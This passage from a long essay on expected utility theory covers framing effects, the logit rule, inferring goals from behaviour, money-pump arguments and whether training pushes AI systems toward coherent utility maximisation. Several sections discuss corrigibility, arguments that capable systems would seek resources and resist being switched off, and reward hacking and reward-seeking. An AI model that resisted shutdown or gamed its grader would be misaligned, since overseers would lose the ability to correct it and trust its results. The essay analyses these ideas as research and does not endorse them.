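Habit is the most like friction. It makes an agent tend to repeat what it did before, and an observer can measure its strength by how much better an alternative must be before the agent switches.

Context is harder to treat as a disturbance like friction. Starmer describes a 1981 experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600. In one group, 72% preferred a programme that would save 200 people for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group chose between the same programmes, described by the number who would die, and only 22% preferred the certain one. A physicist can reduce friction by polishing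 a ramp, but an experimenter has to word the question somehow. If neither wording shows what people would choose without the disturbance, we cannot tell its size or direction.

The effects of limited computation are also harder to predict than those of friction, which always slows a sliding block. An agent that cannot work out the best option may choose the safest, copy someone else or pick at random. The errors can even reverse direction, as they did between Conlisk's version of Allais's questions and the version used by Baillon and colleagues.

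The model would be easier to defend as a simplification if these disturbances shrank as agents became more capable, but the evidence on people is mixed. People usually demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it, which standard theory does not predict. Starmer reports that this gap tends to narrow when people take part repeatedly in certain auctions, perhaps because they learn from missed opportunities. But university staff and practising doctors responded to the disease question much as students did.

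More computing power may not solve the problem either, because more capable agents can take on harder tasks. If an agent has ten options at each step and checks every possible plan, a millionfold increase in speed lets it look only six steps further ahead. Friedman gives a similar example from physics. The vacuum formula is less accurate for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet than for one dropped from a roof, even though the higher ball starts in thinner air, because it falls for longer and reaches a speed at which air resistance matters.

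Raemon (2025), *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, is a post on the online forum LessWrong about the difficulty of building AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. Commenters disagreed about whether AI systems would come to fit the axioms. One expected them to fit better once they could handle tasks that take months. Another replied that evolution has optimised animals for a very long time without making them fit, probably because computation takes a lot of resources. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither establishes how fast any particular departure from the axioms shrinks.

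### The comparison with Newton

The commenters also argued over whether anyone can know in advance where expected utility will work. One compared rejecting its conclusions because the theory has flaws to rejecting one of Newton's predictions because his theory of gravity has flaws. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* drew a strong reply to this comparison, which was that Newton's theory is extremely accurate in nearly every everyday setting, and physicists can prove where it is not. People, animals and language models, the reply continued, regularly depart from utility maximisation, and we have no simple rule for predicting when they will.

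In general relativity, the relative correction to Newton's theory of gravity is roughly GM ÷ (rc²) at a distance r from the centre of a body of mass M, where G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. This is less than one part in a billion at the earth's surface and about two parts in a million at the sun's. Very fast objects need a further correction. An engineer can therefore check whether Newton's theory is accurate enough before using it, but nobody has a similar formula for expected utility.

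A defender of expected utility can point out that nobody had this formula for gravity before Einstein either, and that physicists were right to use Newton's theory for two centuries without knowing its limits. But Newton's theory had a much better record. One of its worst discrepancies was a slight error in Mercury's orbit, whereas about half the people in Conlisk's standard version of the Allais problem violated the independence axiom.

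A better reply is that some conclusions need only a small part of the model to be true. One commenter had seen no convincing case that a capable AI system would accept correction just because its preferences left it open to money pumps. If it would not, its violations of the axioms may not matter to the argument about correction. However, another commenter mentioned a proposal to make AI systems accept being switched off by giving them incomplete preferences. If that works, the conclusion does depend on the completeness axiom. Anyone who uses the simplified model for such an argument should therefore relax its assumptions and check whether the conclusion still follows.

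### Putting some of the friction back

The simplest assumption to relax is that the agent never makes mistakes. A common way to do this is the logit rule, under which the agent usually chooses the better option but makes more mistakes when the options are close:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−λ × (EU(A) − EU(B))))

The number λ measures how reliably the agent chooses. At λ = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as λ grows, its behaviour approaches that of the original model.

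Suppose the earlier agent, for whom $0, $40 and $100 have utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, gives $99 a utility of 0.992. The table shows how often the agent chooses the better option.

| Better option | Worse option | Difference in expected utility | λ = 5 | λ = 20 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% chance of $100 | 80% chance of $40 | 0.05 | 56% | 73% | 99% |
| 60% chance of $100 | $40 for certain | 0.10 | 62% | 88% | over 99.9% |
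| $100 for certain | $40 for certain | 0.50 | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| $100 for certain | $99 for certain | 0.008 | 51% | 54% | 69% |

In the original model, a single choice of the 80% chance of $40 contradicted the agent's measured utilities. With λ = 20, the agent makes that choice 27% of the time, so seeing it once is weak evidence against the model. But the observer can now test how often the agent makes each choice. If it takes the 45% chance of $100 over the 80% chance of $40 in 73 out of 100 trials, λ is about 20, and it should take the 60% chance of $100 over a certain $40 about 88 times out of 100. If it does so only 60 times, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

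The last row of the table shows that the rule mispredicts people's choices. With λ = 20, the agent takes $99 instead of $100 in 46% of cases, which hardly anyone would do. People find this choice easy even though the difference in utility is tiny, so their mistakes must also depend on how hard the options are to compare.

The rule explains people's answers to Allais's questions no better than the simpler kind of random error did. The difference in expected utility between A and B equals the difference between C and D, so the rule predicts that each person will choose A as often as C if λ is the same in both questions. In Conlisk's standard version, far more people chose A than C, so part of the "friction" must be systematic.

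A defender can save the rule by letting λ differ between questions, but then it predicts little more than that each person will choose the better option over half the time. If every option also gets its own adjustment for how attractive its description is, the rule can fit almost any set of frequencies. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2022), in *Economic Theory*, note that on the standard view of science a theory should exclude some outcomes, and a rule this flexible excludes almost none. The extra parameters are useful only if the observer can fix them in advance, for example by setting λ from measurements of how long people take to compare two options.

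It is also hard to tell from λ whether an agent's mistakes are becoming rarer. Multiplying all the utilities by ten and dividing λ by ten leaves every probability unchanged. Setting the utilities of $0 and $100 at 0 and 1 fixes the scale, but a careless agent and one that hardly cares about money can still have the same low λ. If a newer AI system has a higher λ than its predecessor, it may calculate better or it may have stronger preferences about the outcomes in the test. An experimenter could try to separate these explanations by changing something that should affect only mistakes, such as the time allowed for each answer.

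Even a rough value of λ can help show which conclusions still hold when the agent makes ordinary mistakes. With λ = 20, the agent takes $40 instead of $100 about once in 22,000 choices, so a forecast that it will take the $100 is safe. But suppose a plan has ten steps, and the right option at each step is better by only 0.05 in utility. If the mistakes are independent, the agent gets all ten steps right about 4% of the time.

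## Assuming rationality in order to read beliefs and goals from behaviour

A low λ may mean that an agent is careless or that it hardly cares about the prizes. The same difficulty affects every inference from behaviour. An agent's behaviour depends on its beliefs, its goals and how well it acts on both, but an observer sees only the behaviour. Some philosophers conclude that we must assume a good deal of rationality before we can infer anything about beliefs and goals from behaviour. On their view, rationality is a condition for having beliefs and desires, so no experiment could show that people lack it altogether.

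### Ramsey's mirrored gambles

An agent that turns down a bet may doubt that it will win, or it may not care much about the prize. If we raise our estimate of how likely it thinks winning is, we can still explain the choice by lowering our estimate of how much it wants the prize. In *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*, Rabinowicz notes that the philosopher W. V. Quine faced the same problem with translation. A translator who changes a guess about what a sentence means can still explain why a speaker agrees to it by changing a guess about what the speaker believes.

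Ramsey found a way to separate probabilities from utilities, and Davidson and Suppes later used it in their experiments. The observer looks for an event E that makes the agent indifferent between two gambles that mirror each other. Lee illustrates this with a prize of $11:

| | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 |
|---|---|---|
| E happens | $11 | nothing |
| E does not happen | nothing | $11 |

Let p be the probability the agent gives to E. If the agent maximises expected utility, its indifference means that

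p·u(11) + (1 − p)·u(0) = p·u(0) + (1 − p)·u(11),

which simplifies to (2p − 1) × (u(11) − u(0)) = 0. As long as the agent prefers $11 to nothing, p must be one half. The observer has found a probability without knowing any utilities.

The method can go wrong if the agent cares about E itself. For a football fan, a ticket to the final is worth more if their team wins the semi-final, so a bet on the semi-final with that ticket as the prize would mislead the observer. Ramsey therefore required E to be "ethically neutral", which is why the dice with nonsense syllables were useful. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* develops a version of the theorem without this requirement.

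The observer can now measure utilities. Suppose the agent is indifferent between $4 for certain and $11 if E happens. If u(0) = 0 and u(11) = 1, then u(4) = 0.5. Suppose the observer also finds that $1.50 is halfway in utility between nothing and $4, and that $7 is halfway between $4 and $11. Then u(1.50) = 0.25 and u(7) = 0.75. The observer can use these utilities to work out other probabilities. If the agent is indifferent between $1.50 for certain and $11 if it rains, it gives rain a probability of 0.25.

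The observer has assumed expected utility throughout, but can still find that it is false. The utilities of $1.50 and $7 average 0.5, which is the utility of $4, so the agent should be indifferent between $4 for certain and an even chance of $1.50 or $7. A pessimist who always gives 60% of the weight to the worse outcome could have given the same answers about the halfway points, but would now prefer the $4. On the pessimist's scale, $4 is worth 0.4 and the gamble only about 0.35.

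### Davidson leaves the laboratory

Lepore and Ludwig report that Davidson arrived at Stanford in 1951 without a philosophical project of his own, and soon began working on decision theory and measurement with Suppes and J. J. C. McKinsey. In Lee's account, Davidson in these years treated rationality as a convenient simplification, much as Weber had, and one that experiments could refute. The 1957 book by Davidson, Suppes and Siegel supports this. They wrote that if the predictions failed, they would have to reject the combination of the formal model and its empirical interpretation, and could then revise either or both.

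Davidson changed his mind after an experiment with Merrill Carlsmith. Some people's choices were circular at first, but they became steadily more consistent without any reward or feedback, and after six sessions everyone was almost perfectly consistent. Davidson concluded that making choices changes later choices, so a theory with fixed utilities could not predict them accurately. Yet almost all the inconsistencies disappeared when he treated the option each person chose most often as their real preference. He could not construct a formal theory to explain this, and gave up experimental psychology.

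Davidson drew a different lesson from the experiment in a 1971 talk, "Psychology as Philosophy". He said it showed how easily an interpreter can find a consistent pattern in someone's choices, because we tend to dismiss as slips the inconsistencies that fade with repetition. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) writes that he stressed in the talk how central a norm of rationality is to attributing beliefs, intentions and desires.

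Lee thinks Davidson drew the wrong lesson. The growing consistency was evidence for transitivity in the longer term, and Davidson could have kept the model as a simplification that leaves out how people settle into their preferences. The pooled choices are also weaker evidence than they may seem that people had these preferences from the start, because the pool includes the later sessions, when people were already nearly consistent.

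### Is preference like length?

Davidson, in *Mental Events*, defends his view by comparing it with the measurement of length. We can assign lengths to objects only if "longer than" is transitive. Suppose we lay rods side by side and find that A extends beyond B, B beyond C, and C beyond A. We could say that "longer than" is not transitive, but then we could not assign lengths to the rods. We could say that laying rods side by side is the wrong test, but then it is unclear what we meant by "longer". Or we could say that the rods were not rigid. Davidson denies that we have to pick one of these answers, because the principles of measurement together help to define what a rigid object is.

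He thinks the same is true of beliefs and desires, which we can attribute to someone only as parts of a largely coherent pattern. If a person seemed confused about everything, we could not say what they were confused about.

In "Psychology as Philosophy", Davidson concedes that preference is a less extreme case than length, but he doubts that we can clearly say what should convince us that someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A at the same time. Tversky's gambles suggest that we can. If someone switches between comparing prizes and comparing chances, as he expected, we can predict which gambles they will choose in a circle and check whether they repeat the pattern the next day. Regenwetter and colleagues found little evidence that people behave like this, but Tversky knew what to look for. Davidson could reply that we understand such a person only because wanting larger prizes and better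 chances makes sense. This is a good reply, but it requires much less coherence than transitivity across all of a person's choices would.

The comparison is even less help in defending the independence axiom. Psychologists still attribute preferences to people who violate independence, just as physicists kept measuring the lengths of rods after they gave up Euclid's geometry. Prospect theory, for example, represents these preferences with values and decision weights. So even if Davidson is right about transitivity, an interpreter does not have to assume the expected-utility formula.

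Assumptions made for measurement can also hide the behaviour that would refute them. Lee points out that Davidson and Suppes would count someone as indifferent if they chose one of two equivalent gambles on one occasion and the other on a different occasion. Mazeika and colleagues treat GPT-4o similarly when its answer depends on the order of the options. Kahneman and Tversky, who instead assumed that people believed the odds they were told, did not need to define indifference this way, so they could record a reversal of preference when a new wording changed people's choices.

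Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Rejecting Representationalism* that making expected utility theory true by definition would make it uninteresting. Many people will cross town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. An interpreter can always reconcile this with the theory by adding that they enjoy a bargain. But if utility includes every impulse that can move someone to act, we learn very little from the claim that people maximise it. If utility means what we ordinarily call wanting, the claim is a hypothesis, and Meacham and Weisberg think the evidence is against it. They also warn against confusing a representation with a fact about the agent, since we can represent even a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller.

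Davidson's former collaborator Suppes thought that Davidson had exaggerated the difficulty of interpreting choices. In Davidson's example, a man who takes an apple rather than a pear may want the apple, or he may want the red fruit, the fruit on his left or the one he saw first. Davidson thought that settling such questions required a theory of what the man's words mean. Suppes (1985), in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, replied that this is an ordinary problem of experimental design. An experimenter can swap the positions or offer a green apple, just as a physicist rules out other causes of a particle's movement. Suppes also pointed to the many studies of animals' preferences, for instance among sugar solutions. He thought that young children, too, develop beliefs about what they can safely do long before they master language.

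The philosopher Daniel Dennett required less of an agent than Davidson did. To take Dennett's *intentional stance* towards something is to treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. A person playing against a chess program can often predict its reply by assuming that it wants to win and notices obvious threats, without knowing how the program works. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way has beliefs and desires, whether or not it can speak. But if the program keeps giving away its queen, we may predict it better by studying how its programmers built it. Even when the strategy succeeds, this is only weak evidence for expected utility, because an agent can notice obvious threats without weighing outcomes by their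 probabilities.

### A system that always goes left

We cannot avoid these assumptions by choosing the simplest explanation that fits everything an agent does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show why in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes.

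Consider a system that goes left at every junction. At least three explanations fit:

| What the system wants | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| To go left | 1 for left, 0 for right | Chooses the highest score |
| To go right | 0 for left, 1 for right | Chooses the lowest score |
| Nothing | 0 for both | Goes left whatever the scores |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even if an observer knows what an agent would do in every situation, any reward function is compatible with that behaviour, given a suitable planner. Watching the agent for longer will therefore not help identify its reward function.

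They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A reward function and a planner together generate the agent's behaviour, so they cannot be much simpler than the behaviour. But we can construct each explanation in the table from the behaviour with a few short instructions, so all three are close to the simplest possible. Reversing both the reward function and the planner of any explanation also takes very little code. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish an agent that pursues a goal from one that has the opposite goal and pursues it perversely. This conclusion depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation had the shortest code.

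Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that an explanation people would find reasonable is probably more complex than the ones in the table. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. To separate what people want from this bias, we would need to know its size in each case, which their choices don't determine.

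Even if the competent system that wants left and the perverse one that wants right behave identically everywhere, anyone who wants to help the system needs to know which it is. A helper who always takes it left fails completely if it wants right. A helper who tosses a coin is wrong half the time in either case, and no policy guarantees a smaller expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general theorem with the same bound of one half. The distinction also matters for forecasts, because the system that wants right would start going right if further training cured its perversity without changing its goal.

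If we block the left-hand passage, a system that wants to reach the left side and plans well will look for another route, while one with a fixed habit of turning left will push against the barrier. This test can rule out a habit we specified beforehand, but not a system that wants to avoid the left side and consistently acts against its own goal, because that system would take the same detour at this obstacle and every other. We therefore have to assume that the system tends to pursue what it wants rather than the opposite.

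People often agree about one another's aims and mistakes, even though the theorem applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that nobody could learn them from observation alone.

Looking inside the agent may also help. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which only four tens can beat. Bob plays confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his behaviour, that he has the four tens. If we could read the procedure she used, we could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But we would have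 to know what each part of the procedure stands for, and nobody labels the parts of a brain or a learned system the way programmers usually give variables meaningful names.

### Assuming the wrong kind of rationality

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the study of how to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. Researchers usually have to assume a planner, most often perfect optimisation or the logit rule, which they call Boltzmann rationality.

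*Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example of how the logit rule can mislead. A simulated agent on a grid can see only a few steps ahead, so it walks to a nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away. An observer who assumes the logit rule will conclude that the distant reward is not much better. In the simulations, assuming the wrong model of how the agent plans harmed the observer's inferences far more than the agent's irrationality did. When the observer knew how the agent planned, some kinds of irrationality made the agent's goals easier to infer.

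The logit rule is safer than assuming perfect optimisation. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that inference based on optimality is not robust to any error about how the agent plans. Under the logit rule, the observer can make many kinds of error and still infer a reward function that leads to the right actions. But *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that very small errors in the assumed planner can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. These findings are compatible, because a method can be robust to many kinds of error and still fail badly with others.

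A model can fit an agent's past behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about its beliefs and goals. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour alone is not enough to determine an agent's rewards, its beliefs and how much it discounts the future. For example, suppose a student studies every evening for an exam. An observer who assumes that the student never thinks ahead can fit this behaviour perfectly by supposing that the student enjoys studying. If the teacher cancels the exam, the observer will wrongly expect the studying to continue.

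Outside knowledge can help us interpret behaviour. For example, we can reasonably assume that a tennis player who is serving wants to win the game, and use this to infer the player's beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also notes that, for some new circumstances, all the explanations that fit the observed behaviour lead to the same predictions.

Even an observer who knows how an agent discounts the future and how its environment works cannot fully recover its rewards from its choices. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this remains true when the agent follows the logit rule exactly. For example, we could reward the agent for entering a room and impose a later penalty that exactly cancels the reward. This would not change the agent's choices, so the observer could not detect it from them.

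The problem also affects language models, which companies often train on people's choices between pairs of answers. Suppose people choose answer A over answer B 73% of the time. Under the logit rule with λ = 1, A is worth one unit more than B. But A may be longer, and people may habitually favour longer answers. If this habit adds two units to A's apparent value, B is actually worth one unit more. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that any set of rewards can fit such comparisons if we allow suitable habits. Collecting more of the same comparisons or using a larger reward model cannot remove the ambiguity. Suppes's approach might, since an experimenter could vary the length of the answers while keeping their content the same. The experimenter would still have to assume that people favour longer answers only out of habit.

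### What can still be refuted

If we have to assume that an agent is rational before we can interpret its choices, it may seem that its choices can never show that assumption to be wrong. Rabinowicz examines a case of this in Davidson's later work. Davidson wanted to infer what a speaker means, believes and wants from which sentences the speaker would prefer to be true. The interpreter first has to identify logical words such as "not" by assuming that the speaker's preferences satisfy certain axioms. But the axioms are stated using those words, so the interpreter cannot check whether the preferences satisfy them before identifying the words.

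Rabinowicz's answer is that the interpreter guesses which expression means "not both", uses it to define the other logical words, and then checks whether the speaker's preferences satisfy the axioms. If they do not, the interpreter tries another expression. If every guess fails, they can look for a different kind of evidence. A single choice may not refute the assumption of rationality, but repeated failure can give good reason to drop it.

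How much an observer needs to assume depends on what they want to infer:

| What the observer assumes | What they can infer | What would count against the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tends to choose what it prefers, and its preferences are stable | A ranking of the options | Circular choices that recur predictably |
| The agent also believes the stated odds and maximises expected utility | Utilities | Choosing A and D in Allais's questions |
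| The agent maximises expected utility, but its beliefs are unknown | Utilities and probabilities | Preferring $4 to an even chance of $1.50 or $7 |
| The agent follows the logit rule and plans many steps ahead | Rewards for long sequences of actions, though not uniquely | Going for a larger reward only once it is a few steps away |

None of the observations in the last column is conclusive, because the agent may have misunderstood the question or changed its mind. But an observer can test one assumption while relying on others that have separate support. Kahneman and Tversky, for example, assumed that people believed the stated odds, and found that their choices violated independence. They could reject independence and still attribute preferences to people. Someone who chooses A and D in Allais's questions presumably still prefers $5 million to $1 million, and we could confirm this by offering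 a direct choice.

No behaviour can count against the assumption that an agent pursues its goals rather than their opposites. We accept it for people partly because we know from our own lives what people tend to want. We have much less background knowledge about learned systems. An observer can still specify a goal and a planner in advance, along with the choices that would lead them to reject the combination.

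## From how agents should choose to how AI systems will choose

We can test a guess about an agent's goals only against the agent's choices. AI systems that do not exist yet have made no choices, so forecasts about them need other support. One approach is to start from how an agent should choose and argue that a capable enough agent will choose that way. Friedman and Savage made a similar argument about people in 1952, but it left a gap that the argument about AI has to fill.

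### The appeal of the axioms as evidence

Friedman and Savage had little direct evidence about the decisions they wanted to explain, such as buying insurance, but they thought the plausibility of the axioms provided indirect evidence. Because readers would not deliberately violate any of the axioms, Friedman and Savage saw some reason to think that people avoid flagrant violations. They also thought the axioms bring to mind many everyday implications that casual observation had not contradicted.

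Starmer doubts that casual observation can test the axioms. They mostly concern consistency between choices, so testing transitivity means seeing the same person choose between A and B, between B and C, and between A and C. We seldom see all three choices outside an experiment. Imagining what one would choose is no better as a test, because people who accept a principle tend to imagine themselves obeying it.

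The rest of the argument is that if people accept an axiom as a principle they would not deliberately violate, they probably behave in accordance with it. Starmer points out that this assumes people rarely break principles they accept. But Savage broke his own axiom when Allais questioned him, and three-quarters of the people who told Nielsen and Rehbeck that they wanted to obey the independence axiom went on to violate it. People also break principles that are less open to dispute than independence. Hardly anyone thinks that rewording a choice should change the answer, yet people's answers to the disease question changed when it was reworded.

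Economists' attachment to appealing principles has also affected which theories they take seriously. The 1979 version of prospect theory implied that people would make a particular kind of circular choice, and the economist John Quiggin called this an "undesirable result". Starmer looked for the pattern in a 1999 experiment and found strong evidence of it. The evidence on circular choices in general is disputed, as the argument over Tversky's gambles shows, but an unusual prediction is a reason to test a theory before rejecting it.

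Selection might supply the missing premise. If markets drive out people who violate the axioms, those who remain may obey the axioms whether or not they have thought about them. Starmer considers this possible, but thinks the argument needs evidence that real markets favour expected utility in particular.

### The argument about AI

Some writers on AI have argued from the cost of breaking the axioms instead of their appeal. In 2007 and 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system that does not maximise expected utility has "vulnerabilities", which make it lose resources for no benefit. An AI system that could rewrite itself would have a reason to remove them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made a related argument in 2019: if an agent is not defeating its own aims, we can describe it as having consistent probabilities and utilities. The argument has four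 steps:

1. If an agent's preferences violate any of the four axioms, someone can offer it a series of trades that it will accept and that will certainly leave it worse off.
2. Capable AI systems will not be open to such losses.
3. Their preferences will therefore satisfy the axioms, so they will choose as if they maximised expected utility.
4. Knowing this helps us predict what they will do.

The second step plays the same role as Friedman and Savage's missing premise. It requires only that developers, competition between products, and AI systems that help build other AI systems will together remove weaknesses that cause losses, not that AI systems accept the axioms as principles. People who accept the argument often add that the resulting systems will try to acquire resources and will resist being switched off.

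### Two money pumps

The first step depends on money pumps. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea, and will pay a cent for any drink it prefers to the one it has. It starts with coffee and a dollar.

| Offer | The agent gives up | The agent receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Coffee and 1 cent | Tea | $0.99 |
| Second | Tea and 1 cent | Milk | $0.98 |
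| Third | Milk and 1 cent | Coffee | $0.97 |

The agent has its coffee back and is three cents poorer. The trader can repeat the offers until the money runs out.

This simple pump works only on an agent that does not look ahead. If the agent knows that exactly these three offers are coming, it sees that giving up the tea will lead to coffee, which it likes less. So it stops after the first trade, with tea and 99 cents, which it prefers to what it started with. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson develops more elaborate pumps for agents that know all the offers in advance.

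The second pump targets incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent cannot rank a Fabergé egg against its long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make it choose the egg. But the agent cannot rank the egg plus a dollar against the album either. Philosophers call this a preferential gap.

The agent starts with the egg and a dollar. A trader offers the album for both, and the agent may accept, because it does not prefer what it has. The trader then offers the egg, without the dollar, for the album, and the agent may accept again. If it makes both trades, it ends up with only the egg, although it could have kept the dollar too.

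The agent's preferences allow both trades but require neither. An agent with circular preferences, by contrast, prefers to make every trade if it considers one offer at a time.

### Is there a theorem?

Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that any theorem establishes the first step of the argument. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem connect axioms to utilities and do not mention losses. Dutch book arguments, which describe sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's probabilities but not its preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem does concern strategies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. In Thornley's view, Omohundro overlooked completeness.

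Money pumps are not theorems either, because they rely on assumptions about how the agent behaves. EJT describes how an agent can avoid the second pump by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, this agent will not accept the egg alone, so it keeps the album. Keeping the album does not go against its preferences, since it does not prefer the egg to the album.

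The policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the policy did force an agent to choose C over B, which it prefers, because B is worse than an option A that the agent turned down earlier. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. Turning down A could therefore only lead to something worse, and an agent that foresaw this would have taken A.

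A simpler policy, which EJT credits to John Wentworth, is to trade only for something strictly better. This also blocks the pump, but the agent can miss a gain. An agent that starts with the egg will refuse to swap it for the album, even if it could then have traded the album for the egg and a dollar.

Gustafsson gives a money pump for incomplete preferences in which the agent's preferences require each trade. It assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen. EJT replies that a forecast about AI must instead assume that AI systems will in fact ignore the options they have turned down, and a system that follows the blocking policy does not ignore them. This gap between how agents should choose and how AI systems will choose also affects the arguments for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's pumps for those axioms assume complete preferences.

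Some readers thought the title unfair. They pointed out that the theorems are real and concern consistency, even if their assumptions may not hold for AI. One asked for an example of a powerful, useful system that has incomplete preferences and would not seem foolish. Another suggested two examples, a system for which a complete ranking would take too much computation and a system that copies people's incomplete preferences.

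Charlie Steiner raised a more serious difficulty in a comment. An agent that follows the policy starts to look as if it has complete preferences. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar for the album, it behaves as if the album were at least as good as both together. As it faces more choices, it fills more gaps in its apparent preferences, so an observer who arrives late may see a nearly complete ranking.

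Steiner's point supports the argument about AI but weakens the forecast. If one copy of the agent was offered the album first and gave it up for the egg, while another gave up the egg for the album, the two would end up with different rankings. A forecaster who doesn't know which offers an agent has received can predict that it will become more consistent, but not which ranking it will end up with.

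### Keeping to a plan

A similar escape exists for the independence axiom. Suppose an agent makes the common choices in Allais's questions and holds a ticket in the 100-ticket draw that pays $1 million on numbers 1 to 11. It prefers a 10% chance of $5 million, so it pays a dollar to switch to a gamble that pays $5 million on numbers 1 to 10.

If someone now announces that the number is between 1 and 11, the agent has ten chances in eleven of winning $5 million. Suppose it would rather have a certain $1 million, and pays another dollar to switch back. It ends up with $1 million, minus the $2 it paid to switch twice. If the number is above 11, it wins nothing and has lost the $1 it paid for the first switch. Either way, it would have done better to keep its original ticket.

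In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond showed that independence follows from two conditions. The agent must carry out its plans, and at each stage it must consider only what can still happen. The agent with the ticket meets the second condition but breaks the first. The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed in 1990 that an agent could instead give up the second condition. His *resolute* agent chooses a plan at the start and keeps to it, so it pays for the first switch and refuses the second. It still violates independence, but the trader cannot guarantee that it loses money.

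A *sophisticated* agent predicts that it would switch back, so it never buys the gamble. This avoids the loss but leaves the agent with a ticket it likes less. It might even pay the trader to withdraw the second offer, and so pay for a plan that a resolute agent could follow for free.

Critics of resolute choice object that it can require an agent to act against what it prefers at the moment of choice. This is a strong objection to a theory of what rationality demands, but it matters less for forecasting how AI systems will choose. Developers might train a system to keep to its plans, and a system that remembers its commitments may be more useful than one that reconsiders them at every step.

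### What immunity is worth

The continuity axiom causes a different problem for the first step. An agent that will pay a penny to avoid any chance of some terrible outcome, whether one in ten or one in a trillion, violates continuity. It may seem to pay too much, but it gets the lower risk it paid for, so it does not suffer a certain loss. Nobody has found a money pump that imposes a certain loss on agents for violating continuity.

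Even where a money pump exists, an agent may have little reason to protect itself against it. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, have the right goods and meet the agent at the right times. Satisfying the axioms also does not protect an agent from fraud, threats or traders who know more than it does. A developer with limited time may gain more by teaching a system to recognise false invoices than by removing circular preferences that nobody will discover.

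A company's board can have circular preferences. Suppose three directors vote on three plans. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Many boards vote by majority despite fierce competition between companies, presumably because the benefits of voting outweigh the losses from circular preferences.

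Removing a violation can also lead to worse outcomes by the system's own preferences. Suppose a system with the circular preferences about drinks designs a successor with transitive preferences. The successor must lack at least one of the original preferences. If it prefers tea to milk, it may spend money to get tea when its designer would rather have milk. The designer may therefore prefer to give the successor the same circular preferences.

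These points don't rule out a weaker version of the second step, that pressure to perform well should bring AI systems closer to the axioms in situations that they often meet and in which mistakes are serious. In 2015, Yudkowsky defended the related claim that a sufficiently optimised agent will *appear* coherent to people, who will be unable to find any violations that remain. Approximate consistency is more plausible than perfect consistency, but it allows a system to behave quite differently in rare or new situations, which often matter most in forecasts about safety.

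The fourth step fails unless we know something about the system's goals. If utility can depend on the order of events, even the agent that paid three cents to get its coffee back counts as maximising utility, because it could have wanted tea, then milk, then coffee. As with Allais's questions, describing outcomes this finely makes the claim that an agent maximises utility compatible with any behaviour.

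The claim can become informative once it specifies a system's goals. A system whose goal is to win as many chess games as possible, at any time and place, has reason to acquire more computers and to avoid being switched off. A system whose only goal is to win its current game has much less reason to do either. Both systems can satisfy all four axioms, so predictions about whether a system will seek power or try to survive depend mainly on its goals and how far into the future they extend.

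### Does training supply the pressure?

Most AI systems will not face a money pump, but all of them are trained. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a system's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The usual aim is to raise the average score. That average is an expected utility with the score as the utility, so a system that got the best possible average on every training task would choose like an expected-utility maximiser in those tasks. Training would tend to remove a preference for certainty that lowered the average score.

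Training is a better source of pressure than imaginary traders, but it acts only on what happens in training. If no task includes a circular series of trades, circular preferences won't lower a system's score. A system may also score well through many separate habits. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a program that learned to spin a boat in circles because this earned points. Researchers call this kind of unintended behaviour reward-hacking, but the program had no concept of reward.

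*Reward-seeking*, by contrast, means choosing actions because of what the system believes the grader will reward. A reward-seeking system and one that pursues what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by changing the systems' beliefs.

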